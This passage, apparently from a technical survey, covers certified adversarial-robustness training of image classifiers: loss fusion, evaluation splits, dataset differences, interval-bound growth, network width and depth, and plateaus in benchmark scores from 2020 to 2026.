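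A small case shows why the result can also be tighter. Suppose there are three classes, and the correct one leads the other two by g₁ = 1 + t and g₂ = 1 − t, where the attacker can choose any t from −1 to 1. Each lead can fall to 0, so separate bounds allow both to be 0 together. That gives S = 3 and a loss of 1.099. In fact one lead rises whenever the other falls. Between 0 and 2 the straight line is 1 − 0.432g, and adding the two lines cancels t:

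S ≤ 1 + (1 − 0.432g₁) + (1 − 0.432g₂) = 3 − 0.432 × 2 ≈ 2.135

The loss is then at most 0.759, which is the exact worst case. Xu and colleagues prove that fusion never gives a looser bound than the slower method if both start from the same intervals for the gᵢ. In practice, fusion takes its intervals from IBP, while the slower method computes tighter ones, so the advantage can disappear. Kaulen and colleagues ran CROWN-IBP without fusion on CIFAR-10 because this generally gave better results.

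Fusion reduced training time moderately on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and made training practical on TinyImageNet, which has 200. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data with CNN7 took 56 seconds without fusion and 33 seconds with it. On TinyImageNet, the unfused method ran out of memory on four GPUs with a batch of 100 images. A batch of 12 fit, but one pass took 4,344 seconds (72 minutes). The fused method could process 600 images at a time and took 98 seconds per pass.

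Loss fusion therefore made it practical to train with linear bounds on the two larger datasets. IBP could be used on them without it, as Gowal and colleagues' network shows. The later methods that mix IBP with attacks never had the overhead that fusion removes. Even Xu and colleagues used pure IBP for the last 500 of their 800 epochs on TinyImageNet.

### Which pictures count towards the score

Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. Certified training benchmarks mostly use only two sets.

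Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is measured on the 10,000 public test images. TinyImageNet also has 10,000 test images, but its creators released them without labels, according to Olympus' software documentation, *Tiny ImageNet*. Researchers therefore use the 10,000 labelled validation images. ImageNet's test labels are private too, so scores on the downscaled version come from its validation set, which has 50,000 images, 50 per class, but Gowal and colleagues reported on a set of 10,000.

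The wording in papers can obscure which split they use for evaluation. Mao and colleagues write that they certify on the validation set of all three datasets, although MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no official validation set. Xu and colleagues call the evaluation images the test set throughout.

Researchers also commonly choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the weight of the IBP loss, using the same images on which they evaluate their networks. Kaulen et al. cite CTBENCH and Shi et al. as examples. They call the practice "clearly problematic" but follow it in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. A setting can do well on a particular set of 10,000 images partly by luck, and luck matters more as researchers try more settings. In a similar practice, earlier papers trained each network from three random starting points and published only the best result, according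 to Mao et al.

To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned on 20% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, which they had held out, and used the test set only to score the chosen networks. The resulting trade-off curves were worse throughout for every method at 2/255, and almost throughout at 8/255. They conclude that published results substantially overstate how well the networks would do on new pictures. If the networks tuned this way trained on only the remaining 40,000 pictures, some of the gap reflects the smaller training set. The experiment also covers only CIFAR-10. Holding out a fifth of the training data would hurt training more on TinyImageNet, where it would leave just 400 pictures per class.

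### What changes from one dataset to the next

| Dataset | Picture | Input values | Classes | Training pictures | Training pictures per class | Usual radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | about 6,000 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 100,000 | 500 | 1/255 |
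| Downscaled ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 1,000 | 1.28 million | 732 to 1,300 | 1/255 |

No column rises or falls at every step from one dataset to the next. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, the number of classes stays at ten, while the subject changes from digits on a plain background to photographs. From CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet, each picture has four times as many values, there are 20 times as many classes with a tenth as many examples each, and the radius drops to a half or an eighth of its CIFAR-10 value. From TinyImageNet to downscaled ImageNet, the resolution and radius stay the same. There are five times as many classes and almost thirteen times as many training pictures, so each class has about two and a half times as many pictures on average.

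The radius is the hardest of these to compare. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a pixel value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. At 1/255 on TinyImageNet, it can only reach 127 or 129. Measured per value, the attacker on TinyImageNet has an eighth of the freedom. The largest ℓ2 distance, which an attacker reaches by moving all d values by the full radius ε, is ε√d:

| Dataset and radius | Brightness steps per value | Largest ℓ2 distance |
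|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 25.5 | 2.80 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2 | 0.435 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 8 | 1.739 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1 | 0.435 |

By this measure TinyImageNet allows a quarter of the change that CIFAR-10 allows at 8/255, and exactly as much as CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its radius is half of 2/255, but its images have four times as many values, which doubles the ℓ2 size of the largest allowed change. Enlarging 32-by-32 pictures to 64 by 64 by repeating each pixel four times also doubles the ℓ2 distance between them. Relative to how far apart the pictures are, the TinyImageNet attacker is therefore again the weaker one, and the two tasks aren't equally hard even at 2/255.

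Higher resolution alone doesn't necessarily make certification harder. Suppose a classifier averages each 2-by-2 block of a 64-by-64 picture and then classifies the 32-by-32 result. If no value in a block changes by more than ε, the average doesn't either, so any certificate for the small picture holds for the large one at the same radius. In ordinary classification, higher resolution helps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained residual networks of the same relative width on the same 1,000 classes and reached accuracies of 33.4% at 16 by 16 pixels, 54.6% at 32 by 32 and 67.7% at 64 by 64. The networks for larger pictures were also deeper, which may account for part of the gain.

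A low score on TinyImageNet can therefore have several causes. The network must distinguish 200 classes and has only 500 training examples of each, and both would lower its accuracy even without an attacker. In CTBENCH, CNN7 with ordinary training has a standard accuracy of 47.96% on TinyImageNet and 91.27% on CIFAR-10. The certified accuracy of MTL-IBP is 58% of the ordinarily trained network's standard accuracy on TinyImageNet, compared with 71% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 39% at 8/255. This rough comparison places TinyImageNet between the two CIFAR-10 settings.

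Training length also varies between datasets. Xu and colleagues made 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10, 800 through TinyImageNet and 240 through downscaled ImageNet. Separating the causes would require experiments that change one thing at a time, such as training on ten TinyImageNet classes, or on the 16-, 32- and 64-pixel versions of ImageNet at the same radius.

### How far downscaled ImageNet is from the original

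ImageNet photographs come in many sizes. For ordinary training, as *ASP* describes, researchers resize them to 256 by 256 pixels and crop them to 224 by 224, so each input has 150,528 values. Each image in the downscaled version has 12,288 values, about a twelfth as many.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared six ways of shrinking the images and chose the box method, which replaces each block of pixels with its average. When a 500 by 375 photograph is reduced to 64 by 64, each new pixel averages about 46 old ones, so fur, lettering and small objects blur or vanish. The method also squeezes every photograph into a square, which shrinks this one's width by a quarter relative to its height. Many classes remain recognizable, but some are much harder to identify than others. At 32 by 32 pixels, one of their networks included the correct class in its top five predictions for every trolleybus but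 only 26% of plastic bags.

The same averaging argument extends the guarantee to full-size photographs. A system that shrinks a full-size photograph with the box method and passes it to a certified 64-by-64 network is certified at the same radius. The argument fails for bicubic and Lanczos shrinking because they use some negative weights, which can enlarge a perturbation. Such a system would gain nothing from the extra detail in the full-size photograph, however. A certified network would have to process that detail directly to use it.

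With the same layers and strides as on downscaled ImageNet, CNN7 would have about 10 million ReLU neurons for a 224-by-224 picture instead of 820,000. Its first fully connected layer would have 401,408 inputs, and therefore 206 million weights with the standard 512 neurons, or 411 million with the 1,024 neurons that De Palma used for 1,000 classes. Researchers would have to shrink the picture earlier in the network or replace that layer, and the result would no longer be the benchmark network.

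Chrabaszcz and colleagues offer some evidence that small images can substitute for large ones. The best learning rates stayed in a similar range across their three resolutions and several network widths, even when the computation needed for training differed by a factor of up to 100. Their largest images were 64 by 64 pixels and they used ordinary training, so their experiments leave open whether the settings or the ranking of certified training methods would carry over to larger images.

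## What happens when the network is made wider, deeper or residual

Larger images and more classes ordinarily call for a larger network. Extra layers and channels loosen the initial bounds, so IBP training, unlike ordinary training, has to constrain the weights until the bounds are usable. A larger network can represent more functions, but IBP may rule out so many of them that the trained classifier is no better than a smaller one, or even worse. The outcome depends on whether the network gains channels, layers, or shortcuts around its layers.

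### How fast intervals widen before training

Shi and colleagues calculated how much one layer widens the intervals in an untrained network. Consider a neuron with n inputs (its fan-in), and let every input have an interval of width δ. Before the ReLU, the neuron's own interval has the width

Δ = (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) × δ

If the random starting weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average magnitude is σ√(2/π), so Δ is on average nσ√(2/π) × δ.

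The ReLU then halves the average width. Because the weights are symmetric around zero, an interval centred on c is exactly as likely as one of the same width centred on −c. If neither contains zero, the ReLU keeps the positive one whole and reduces the negative one to a single point. If both contain zero, it keeps Δ/2 + c of one and Δ/2 − c of the other. Either way the pair retains a total width of Δ, or Δ/2 each. A layer followed by a ReLU therefore multiplies the average width by

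gain = (n/2) × σ√(2/π)

Kaiming He and colleagues proposed σ = √(2/n) for ReLU networks in 2015 because it keeps ordinary signals at a constant size from layer to layer. With this σ, the gain is √(n/π), which is 13.54 for a fan-in of 576. PyTorch's default, which earlier certified training papers used, gives a smaller gain of √n/4. The last row of the table multiplies the gains of all six hidden layers of CNN7.

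| Layer of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 | Fan-in | Gain, He | Gain, PyTorch default |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 27 | 2.93 | 1.30 |
| Second and third convolutions, each | 576 | 13.54 | 6.00 |
| Fourth and fifth convolutions, each | 1,152 | 19.15 | 8.48 |
| Hidden fully connected layer | 32,768 | 102.13 | 45.25 |
| All six | | about 20 million | about 150,000 |

With He initialization and no batch normalization, an input interval of width 16/255 would grow to a width of more than a million by the output layer. Doubling a layer's channels doubles the next layer's fan-in, which makes that next layer widen the interval only 1.41 times as much as before. Adding a convolution with 128 input channels multiplies the interval's width by 19.

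Shi and colleagues instead initialize the weights with σ = √(2π)/n, which makes the gain exactly 1 for any fan-in n. For n = 576, the weights are 13.54 times smaller than under He initialization. This shrinks the ordinary signal by the same factor as the intervals, so the bounds are no tighter relative to the signal. The smaller weights prevent the enormous initial losses, but Shi and colleagues note that the weaker signal may harm the first phase of training, when the radius is still small.

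Batch normalization also rescales the signal, which undoes part of the effect. In the first epoch with fully normalized CNN7, the logarithm of the total widening was 16.29 with the default initialization and 11.56 with the new one. Within the first few epochs, these values fell to 11.90 and 11.24.

Shi and colleagues therefore added a penalty that stays active while the radius grows and fades out as the radius reaches its target. It applies whenever the average interval in a layer is more than twice as wide as at the input. A second penalty balances the neurons that are always on against those that are always off. The new starting weights fix the problem that the growth formula correctly predicts at the start of training, but on their own they lowered CNN7's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 32.99% to 32.37%. The two penalties without the new weights raised it to 33.66%, and all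 three together gave 34.42%.

Shortcuts widen intervals in a different way. A residual block adds its input x to the output f(x) of its layers, and IBP adds the two interval widths. With a gain of 1 inside the block, the sum is twice as wide as the input, so eight blocks in a row would widen the interval 256-fold. IBP also treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on x. If f(x) = −x/2, the block's true output is x/2, half as wide as the input, but IBP returns an interval 1.5 times as wide. Shi and colleagues cancel the factor of 2 by halving the weights that follow each shortcut, but this doesn't make IBP account for the dependence between the terms.

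### Propagation tightness

Since rescaling the weights changes the interval widths, width alone is a poor measure of how much IBP loses. Mao and colleagues use a ratio that doesn't depend on scale:

propagation tightness = width of the smallest box containing all true outputs ÷ width of the IBP box

A tightness of 1 means IBP's box is exact, and a value near 0 means it is almost useless. The two-neuron example without its ReLUs has a tightness of 0.5, because the true half-width was 0.2 and IBP returned 0.4.

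For networks with ReLUs, Mao and colleagues calculate the ratio for a very small box around a picture. Inside such a box each neuron stays either on or off, so they drop those that are off and treat the rest as a linear network. On a small MNIST network, this approximation differed from an exact calculation by at most 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05, and by 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

They prove that random networks become less tight as they grow. In a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons, each entry of the combined weight matrix is a sum of d products with random signs. Many of the products cancel, so the true sum grows in proportion to √d, but IBP adds their absolute values, which grow in proportion to d. The ratio of the expected widths is approximately

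√(π / 2d)

For d = 500 this is 0.056. Quadrupling the number of hidden neurons halves it. With ReLUs the value is about 1.41 times higher, because on average only half the neurons are active.

Depth reduces tightness much more than width does. In a network with L layers, each pair of layers contributes at least one such factor, so tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power of L/2 (with the exponent rounded down). With 500 neurons per layer, the limit is 0.3% for four layers and 0.02% for six. The standard deviation σ cancels out of all these formulas, so no choice of starting scale can make a random network tighter. In Mao and colleagues' measurements, Shi's starting weights kept the IBP loss nearly constant as CNN7 became wider, but the network's tightness kept falling.

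IBP training has the opposite effect. Mao and colleagues prove, for linear networks and under conditions on how the two widths change with the weights, that a small step that reduces the gap between the IBP loss and the ordinary loss does not reduce tightness. Their CIFAR-10 experiments measure the effect in ReLU networks, and the table gives results for a four-layer convolutional network. It includes two methods not introduced above. COLT uses no interval bounds in training, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty. The accuracies for both come from earlier papers.

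| Method | Radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
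| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At each radius, standard accuracy falls as tightness rises. However, a network can be certified without high tightness. At 2/255, the IBP-R network is far looser than the IBP network, yet a strong verifier certified it on 10.7 percentage points more of the test set. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracies, so tightness seems more useful at the larger radius.

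Mao and colleagues also varied the size of the box that SABR propagates through CNN7 at 2/255. As they shrank it from the full radius, standard and certified accuracy both improved until the box reached 0.4 times the full radius, where tightness fell below 0.5. Plain IBP makes the network tighter than it needs to be at 2/255, which hurts a large network more because it starts out looser and has to be tightened further.

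### Wider and deeper versions of CNN7

Mao and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with IBP. They measured certified accuracy on the training set, which shows how well a network can fit its data under the IBP constraint. Accuracy rose up to seven layers and then fell, while tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and then rose. The deeper networks fit the training data less well than the seven-layer network did, so overfitting can't explain the decline in accuracy.

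Increasing the width from 0.5 to 16 times that of CNN7, by contrast, improved the fit to the training set at every step, though by less each time, and gradually reduced tightness. This seems to conflict with the result that random wide networks are loose. Part of the explanation is that tightness falls only with the square root of the width, so training has less looseness to reduce than it does after adding layers.

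Mao and colleagues offer a second reason, which is that a narrow layer can enlarge the box around a picture. Suppose a layer compresses a picture with d values into k values and the next layer reconstructs it. If the pictures vary in only k independent ways, the reconstruction can be perfect, but the box around each picture still grows. For a large d and a randomly oriented set of pictures, IBP widens the box by a factor of about 2k/π, and even the smallest possible box grows by about √(2k/π). With k = 100, these factors are 64 and 8. A layer as wide as the picture can copy its input, in which case the box doesn't grow. A network wide enough for ordinary training may therefore be too narrow for IBP.

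The gains from widening the network are mostly small on test images. The table compares the standard CNN7 with a version four times as wide on MNIST and twice as wide on the other datasets.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Standard accuracy, CNN7 → wider | Certified accuracy, CNN7 → wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.83% → 98.86% | 98.10% → 98.23% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.99% → 98.99% | 98.20% → 98.32% |
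| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.44% → 97.66% | 93.26% → 93.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 98.82% → 98.48% | 93.38% → 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93% → 68.06% | 55.85% → 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43% → 80.46% | 60.87% → 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% → 79.89% | 62.84% → 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35% → 47.83% | 34.17% → 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 50.78% → 51.56% | 34.12% → 34.95% |
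| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33% → 25.40% | 19.46% → 19.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.63% → 28.97% | 21.21% → 21.36% |

Mao and colleagues write that the extra width improves certified accuracy in all settings, but their figures show a drop of 0.19 points for IBP at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Several of the gains are no larger than that drop, and De Palma's repeated runs at the same radius suggest that such differences can easily come from chance. The pattern across eleven settings is therefore better evidence than any single result. Mao and colleagues argue that the gains, though small, are comparable to several years of progress in training methods.

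On CIFAR-10, the weakly constrained IBP-R gained the most from width and plain IBP the least, as expected if tightness uses up the extra capacity. But on TinyImageNet, IBP gained more from width than SABR did, so this explanation doesn't fit every result.

Widening a network helps much more when the network is too small. Mao and colleagues trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. Increasing each layer from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%, while tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803. CNN7 is probably already wide enough that more width would help little on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Doubling the width added less than half a point on TinyImageNet, even though that dataset has 20 times as many classes and might be expected to benefit more.

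### Residual and dense networks

Xu and colleagues (2020) and Shi and colleagues (2021) both compared CNN7 with networks from ordinary image classification. Wide ResNet is a residual network with few blocks and many channels. ResNeXt splits the channels inside each residual block into parallel groups. In DenseNet, each layer also receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block.

Xu and colleagues trained with linear bounds and loss fusion, while Shi and colleagues used IBP with the remedies described above. The times are for one pass through the training data and are comparable only within the same paper, because Xu and colleagues used four GPUs and Shi and colleagues used one.

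| Dataset and radius | Source | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Xu | CNN7 | 46.29% | 33.38% | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Xu | DenseNet | 43.97% | 32.43% | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Xu | Wide ResNet | 46.11% | 32.23% | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Xu | ResNeXt | 46.15% | 31.75% | 56 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Shi | CNN7 | 48.28% | 34.42% | 55 |
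| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Shi | Wide ResNet | 48.05% | 34.09% | 115 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Shi | ResNeXt | 46.32% | 33.09% | 103 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Xu | CNN7 | 21.58% | 12.69% | 163 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Xu | DenseNet | 22.04% | 14.56% | 514 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Xu | Wide ResNet | 27.82% | 15.86% | 636 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Xu | ResNeXt | 21.42% | 13.05% | 338 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Shi | CNN7 | 25.71% | 17.64% | 431 |
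| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Shi | Wide ResNet | 25.41% | 17.25% | 400 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Shi | ResNeXt | 21.09% | 14.22% | 431 |

On CIFAR-10, CNN7 has the highest certified accuracy in both papers and takes the least time. On TinyImageNet, all three alternatives beat CNN7 in Xu and colleagues' experiments, with Wide ResNet ahead by 3.17 points in certified accuracy and 6.24 in standard accuracy. But in the other paper, a year later, CNN7 was slightly ahead of Wide ResNet.

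To save training time, Shi and colleagues used a Wide ResNet one-fifth the size of Xu and colleagues'. They also normalized every layer, removed Wide ResNet's final averaging step because it hurt results, tested on whole pictures instead of crops, and trained for 80 passes instead of 800. CNN7 gained 4.95 points from the new recipe, more than Wide ResNet's lead under the old one. Neither paper combined the larger Wide ResNet with the newer recipe, so the reversal doesn't show that CNN7 is the better network for TinyImageNet.

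Training length also mattered more than the choice between CNN7 and Wide ResNet. When Shi and colleagues lengthened CIFAR-10 training from 70 to 160 epochs, certified accuracy rose by 3.23 percentage points for CNN7, 2.80 for Wide ResNet and 3.71 for ResNeXt.

These networks are also much smaller than their names suggest. Shi and colleagues' Wide ResNet has only three residual blocks. With the usual layout, it would have nine weight layers, not counting those in the shortcuts, and about 21.5 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a quarter more than CNN7. Their ResNeXt has three blocks on CIFAR-10 and six on TinyImageNet. All of their networks keep the 512-neuron fully connected layer. The comparisons therefore test different ways of connecting a fairly shallow network, and provide little evidence about networks with 50 or 100 layers.

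On downscaled ImageNet at 1/255, Xu and colleagues trained only a Wide ResNet. It reached a standard accuracy of 16.23%, and its certified accuracy was 8.73%, compared with 6.13% for Gowal and colleagues' network. Because Xu and colleagues didn't train a CNN7 in the same way, the improvement could come from the network, the training method or both.

Training time and memory are real but moderate obstacles at this size. *Position* describes both demands as infeasible when bound-based methods are applied to complex architectures. In Xu and colleagues' measurements, however, training with fused linear bounds took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training of the same network. Memory was the tighter constraint. On TinyImageNet, Wide ResNet needed 39 GB with a batch of 100 images, and CNN7 needed 11 GB.

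Xu and colleagues also trained a small transformer to classify sentences as positive or negative. The attacker could replace up to six words with synonyms. After ordinary training, the transformer had a standard accuracy of 82.0%, but IBP could certify only 0.6% of the test sentences. Certified training with linear bounds gave a standard accuracy of 78.5% and a certified accuracy of 77.4%, and plain IBP came close with 78.4% and 76.6%. Bound propagation can therefore work on a transformer. But the task had two classes and a limited list of substitutions, so the small loss of accuracy is weak evidence about transformers that classify images.

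### What networks could do in principle

These experiments do not rule out that a much better large network exists and training has failed to find it. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that IBP itself does not prevent a network from approximating a continuous function with tight bounds. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box of inputs in that region are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box.

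The proof cuts the function's range into thin slices of height δ/2 and assigns a subnetwork to each. Over a given box, a subnetwork returns exactly 1 if the function stays well above its slice and exactly 0 if it stays well below. The subnetwork can return the whole interval from 0 to 1 only when the function crosses the slice or comes close to it. Adding the slices reproduces the function, and IBP's uncertainty comes from the slices the function crosses and a few at the edges. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to more activation functions and, as Mao and colleagues summarize it, characterizes how hard such networks are to construct.

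*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness statement about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This is compatible with the approximation theorem, which starts with a function and an error and then chooses a network to suit them. The limit starts with a finished network and then finds a statement on which interval analysis fails. A designer can always build another network for that statement, but there will be true statements about the new network that interval analysis cannot prove.

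For any radius α below 1, Mirman and colleagues also construct a set of points, on the order of 1/α in number and at a distance of 2 from each other, that no network with a single hidden layer can classify with an interval proof of robustness at that radius. The regions around the points don't overlap, so a continuous function can separate the classes, and the approximation theorem guarantees that some network with more layers has the required proof. IBP therefore needs some depth, even though depth makes its bounds looser on random networks.

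Training a network is much harder than constructing one as these proofs do. The slice construction starts with full knowledge of the target function, whereas training on CIFAR-10 starts with 50,000 labelled pictures and random weights whose bounds are extremely loose. Training then improves the weights in small steps and has no mechanism for arranging them into slices.

In the depth experiment, training did not produce a 13-layer network with the same certified accuracy as the seven-layer one, although such a network exists if the extra layers have enough channels. Six of its layers can simply copy their input. Values that have passed a ReLU are never negative, so another ReLU leaves them unchanged, and IBP's bounds get no looser in a layer that only copies.

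Mao and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that IBP training reaches a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough. This is consistent with their finding that wider networks fit the training set better. But a network that minimizes the IBP loss on the training images may still have poor accuracy on new ones.

### A limit on size, or too little tuning

The copying argument implies that the decline after seven layers is a failure of training, so better settings might repair it. Mao and colleagues list a single learning rate and schedule for CIFAR-10, and a 13-layer network may need different ones. Shi and colleagues found their starting weights most useful in deep networks, where the intervals grow most, so the effect of the training settings depends on depth.

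Kaulen and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they ran their automatic search for good settings on a five-layer network (CNN5), a nine-layer one (CNN9), and narrow and wide versions of CNN7, then looked for the networks with the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. The wide CNN7 did very well throughout. But the standard CNN7 accounted for more than half of the best networks for SABR, mostly those with high certified accuracy, and for three of the best for MTL-IBP. One CNN5 was among the best for MTL-IBP and another for CROWN-IBP. They mention no CNN9 among the best networks.

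So the extra depth did not help even with tuning, although CNN9 is only two layers deeper than CNN7. The experiment may also favor small networks, because Kaulen and colleagues reduced the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 300 seconds per image. They warn that wider networks might have a larger advantage with more time. The time limit doesn't affect Shi and colleagues' comparison, which certified with IBP bounds alone, or Mao and colleagues' depth test.

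Widening the network brings diminishing returns in these results, though it isn't clear that CNN7 has reached the best width. Doubling the width also has a small effect compared with choosing better settings. On TinyImageNet, doubling CNN7's width raised SABR's certified accuracy by 0.15 points. Kaulen and colleagues kept the standard width and searched for better settings. Their best SABR network reached 28.86% certified accuracy and 40.61% standard accuracy, compared with 20.96% and 30.58% in CTBENCH. They chose the settings using the test images, which inflates the result, but the 7.9-point gain in certified accuracy is far larger than the half-point variation they saw between repeated runs.

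If CNN7 was that far from its best after years as the standard network, a wider or residual network trained once with CNN7's settings may be even further from its own best. The evidence for a real limit is therefore strongest for the depth of plain networks under IBP, where theory predicts the difficulty and two more layers brought no benefit in one tuned experiment. The evidence is weak for residual networks, because their ranking against CNN7 on TinyImageNet, the harder of the two datasets on which Xu and Shi compared them, changed when the training recipe and network size changed.

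## Four meanings of a saturated dataset

Many of the gaps between CNN7 and wider or residual networks are under one percentage point, and whether such a gap is meaningful depends partly on the dataset. Researchers call a dataset saturated when its scores no longer separate methods usefully. The term covers four conditions, each with its own test.

| Condition | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
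| Ceiling | The best scores are close to the highest possible | Compare the best certified accuracy with the standard accuracy of an ordinarily trained network |
| Plateau | Progress has stopped well below that level | Check whether several years of active work have raised the best score by more than the error of measurement |
| Indistinguishability | The gaps between leading methods are smaller than the error of measurement | Compare the methods image by image |
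| Overuse | Researchers have fitted their choices to the test images | Choose the settings on other images, or score the networks on newly collected ones |

The remedies differ too. A harder dataset helps with a ceiling, more test images help with indistinguishability, and new images help with overuse. A plateau may need a different kind of method, or may have no remedy if the data themselves set the limit.

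Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if its top scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, and stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling. But they define the ceiling as the highest score so far, so the best model is always at the ceiling. Certified training has better reference points for a ceiling. A network's certified accuracy can't exceed its standard accuracy, and adversarial training results suggest how much robustness a network of the same size can reach without a proof.

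### Best scores from 2020 to 2026

The table gives the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in the papers that introduced the main methods and in later studies that retuned those methods. A dash means these papers contain no higher score for that year. The last column gives the accuracy under attack of the best adversarially trained CNN7 in CTBENCH or De Palma's experiments.

| Dataset and radius | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Adversarial training, under attack |
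|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.76% | 97.95% | 98.22% | 98.39% | 98.52% | – | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.98% | 93.10% | 93.40% | 93.85% | 93.95% | 94.00% | 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.5% | – | 62.84% | 63.78% | 64.41% | 64.60% | 73.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 33.38% | 34.97% | 35.13% | 35.44% | – | 35.55% | 42.48% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 15.86% | 17.87% | 20.46% | 26.18% | 27.73% | 30.67% | 34.17% |
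| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.73% | – | – | 13.30% | – | 13.96% | 25.34% |

MNIST is near a ceiling only at the smaller radius, 0.1. The best certified accuracy there is 98.52%, within a point of the 99.50% standard accuracy that CNN7 reaches with ordinary training. A better verifier could add at most 0.06 points, because the network with that certified accuracy has 98.58% accuracy under attack.

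At 0.3, the best score is 5.5 points below that standard accuracy and has risen by only 0.15 points since 2023, which looks more like a plateau. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP reach very similar trade-offs after careful tuning, and suspect a "performance barrier". Their highest certified accuracy, 94.00%, came from plain IBP, the oldest of the three. There may be little room left to improve, since the best adversarially trained network withstands attacks on only 95.02% of the images.

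CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows the clearest plateau. The best score has risen by 0.58 points since 2021, which is less than the sampling error of a single score. Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

Standard accuracy has kept improving, however, which certified accuracy alone doesn't show. In 2021, IBP reached 34.97% certified and 48.94% standard accuracy. De Palma's CC-Dist (2026) reached 35.52% certified and 55.13% standard accuracy. It adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that pulls the network's internal features towards those of an adversarially trained network. Better tuning accounts for some of the gain, since Kaulen and colleagues got 35.09% certified and 52.59% standard accuracy from plain IBP.

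The two accuracies also trade off on TinyImageNet, where both are still rising. The best certified accuracy has nearly doubled since 2020. An MTL-IBP network from Kaulen and colleagues holds the 2026 record for certified accuracy and has a standard accuracy of 39.75%. CC-Dist has a lower certified accuracy (27.88%) but a higher standard accuracy (43.78%). The record is only 3.5 points below what an adversarially trained CNN7 achieves under attack, so CNN7 itself may soon limit progress. De Palma also adversarially trained a version of ResNet-18 on this dataset, and it withstood a 40-step PGD attack on 39.98% of the images, compared with 36.07% for CNN7.

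CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is harder to judge. The best certified accuracy rose by 0.94 points in 2023, 0.63 in 2024 and a further 0.19 by 2026. Progress is slowing, but accuracy under attack is still almost nine points higher than certified accuracy.

On downscaled ImageNet, certified accuracy has risen by only 0.66 points since 2023, while standard accuracy has risen by more than five, from 22.73% to 28.17%. Few researchers have tried to improve on these scores, and each attempt takes a lot of compute. On one GPU, De Palma's CC-IBP baseline took about 3.6 days to train and would take an estimated nine days to verify. Kaulen and colleagues' search on the smaller datasets used 300 training runs per method. At 3.6 days per run, the same search on downscaled ImageNet would take about three GPU-years per method. The slow rise in certified accuracy may reflect a lack of attempts, so it is too early to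 call it a plateau.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

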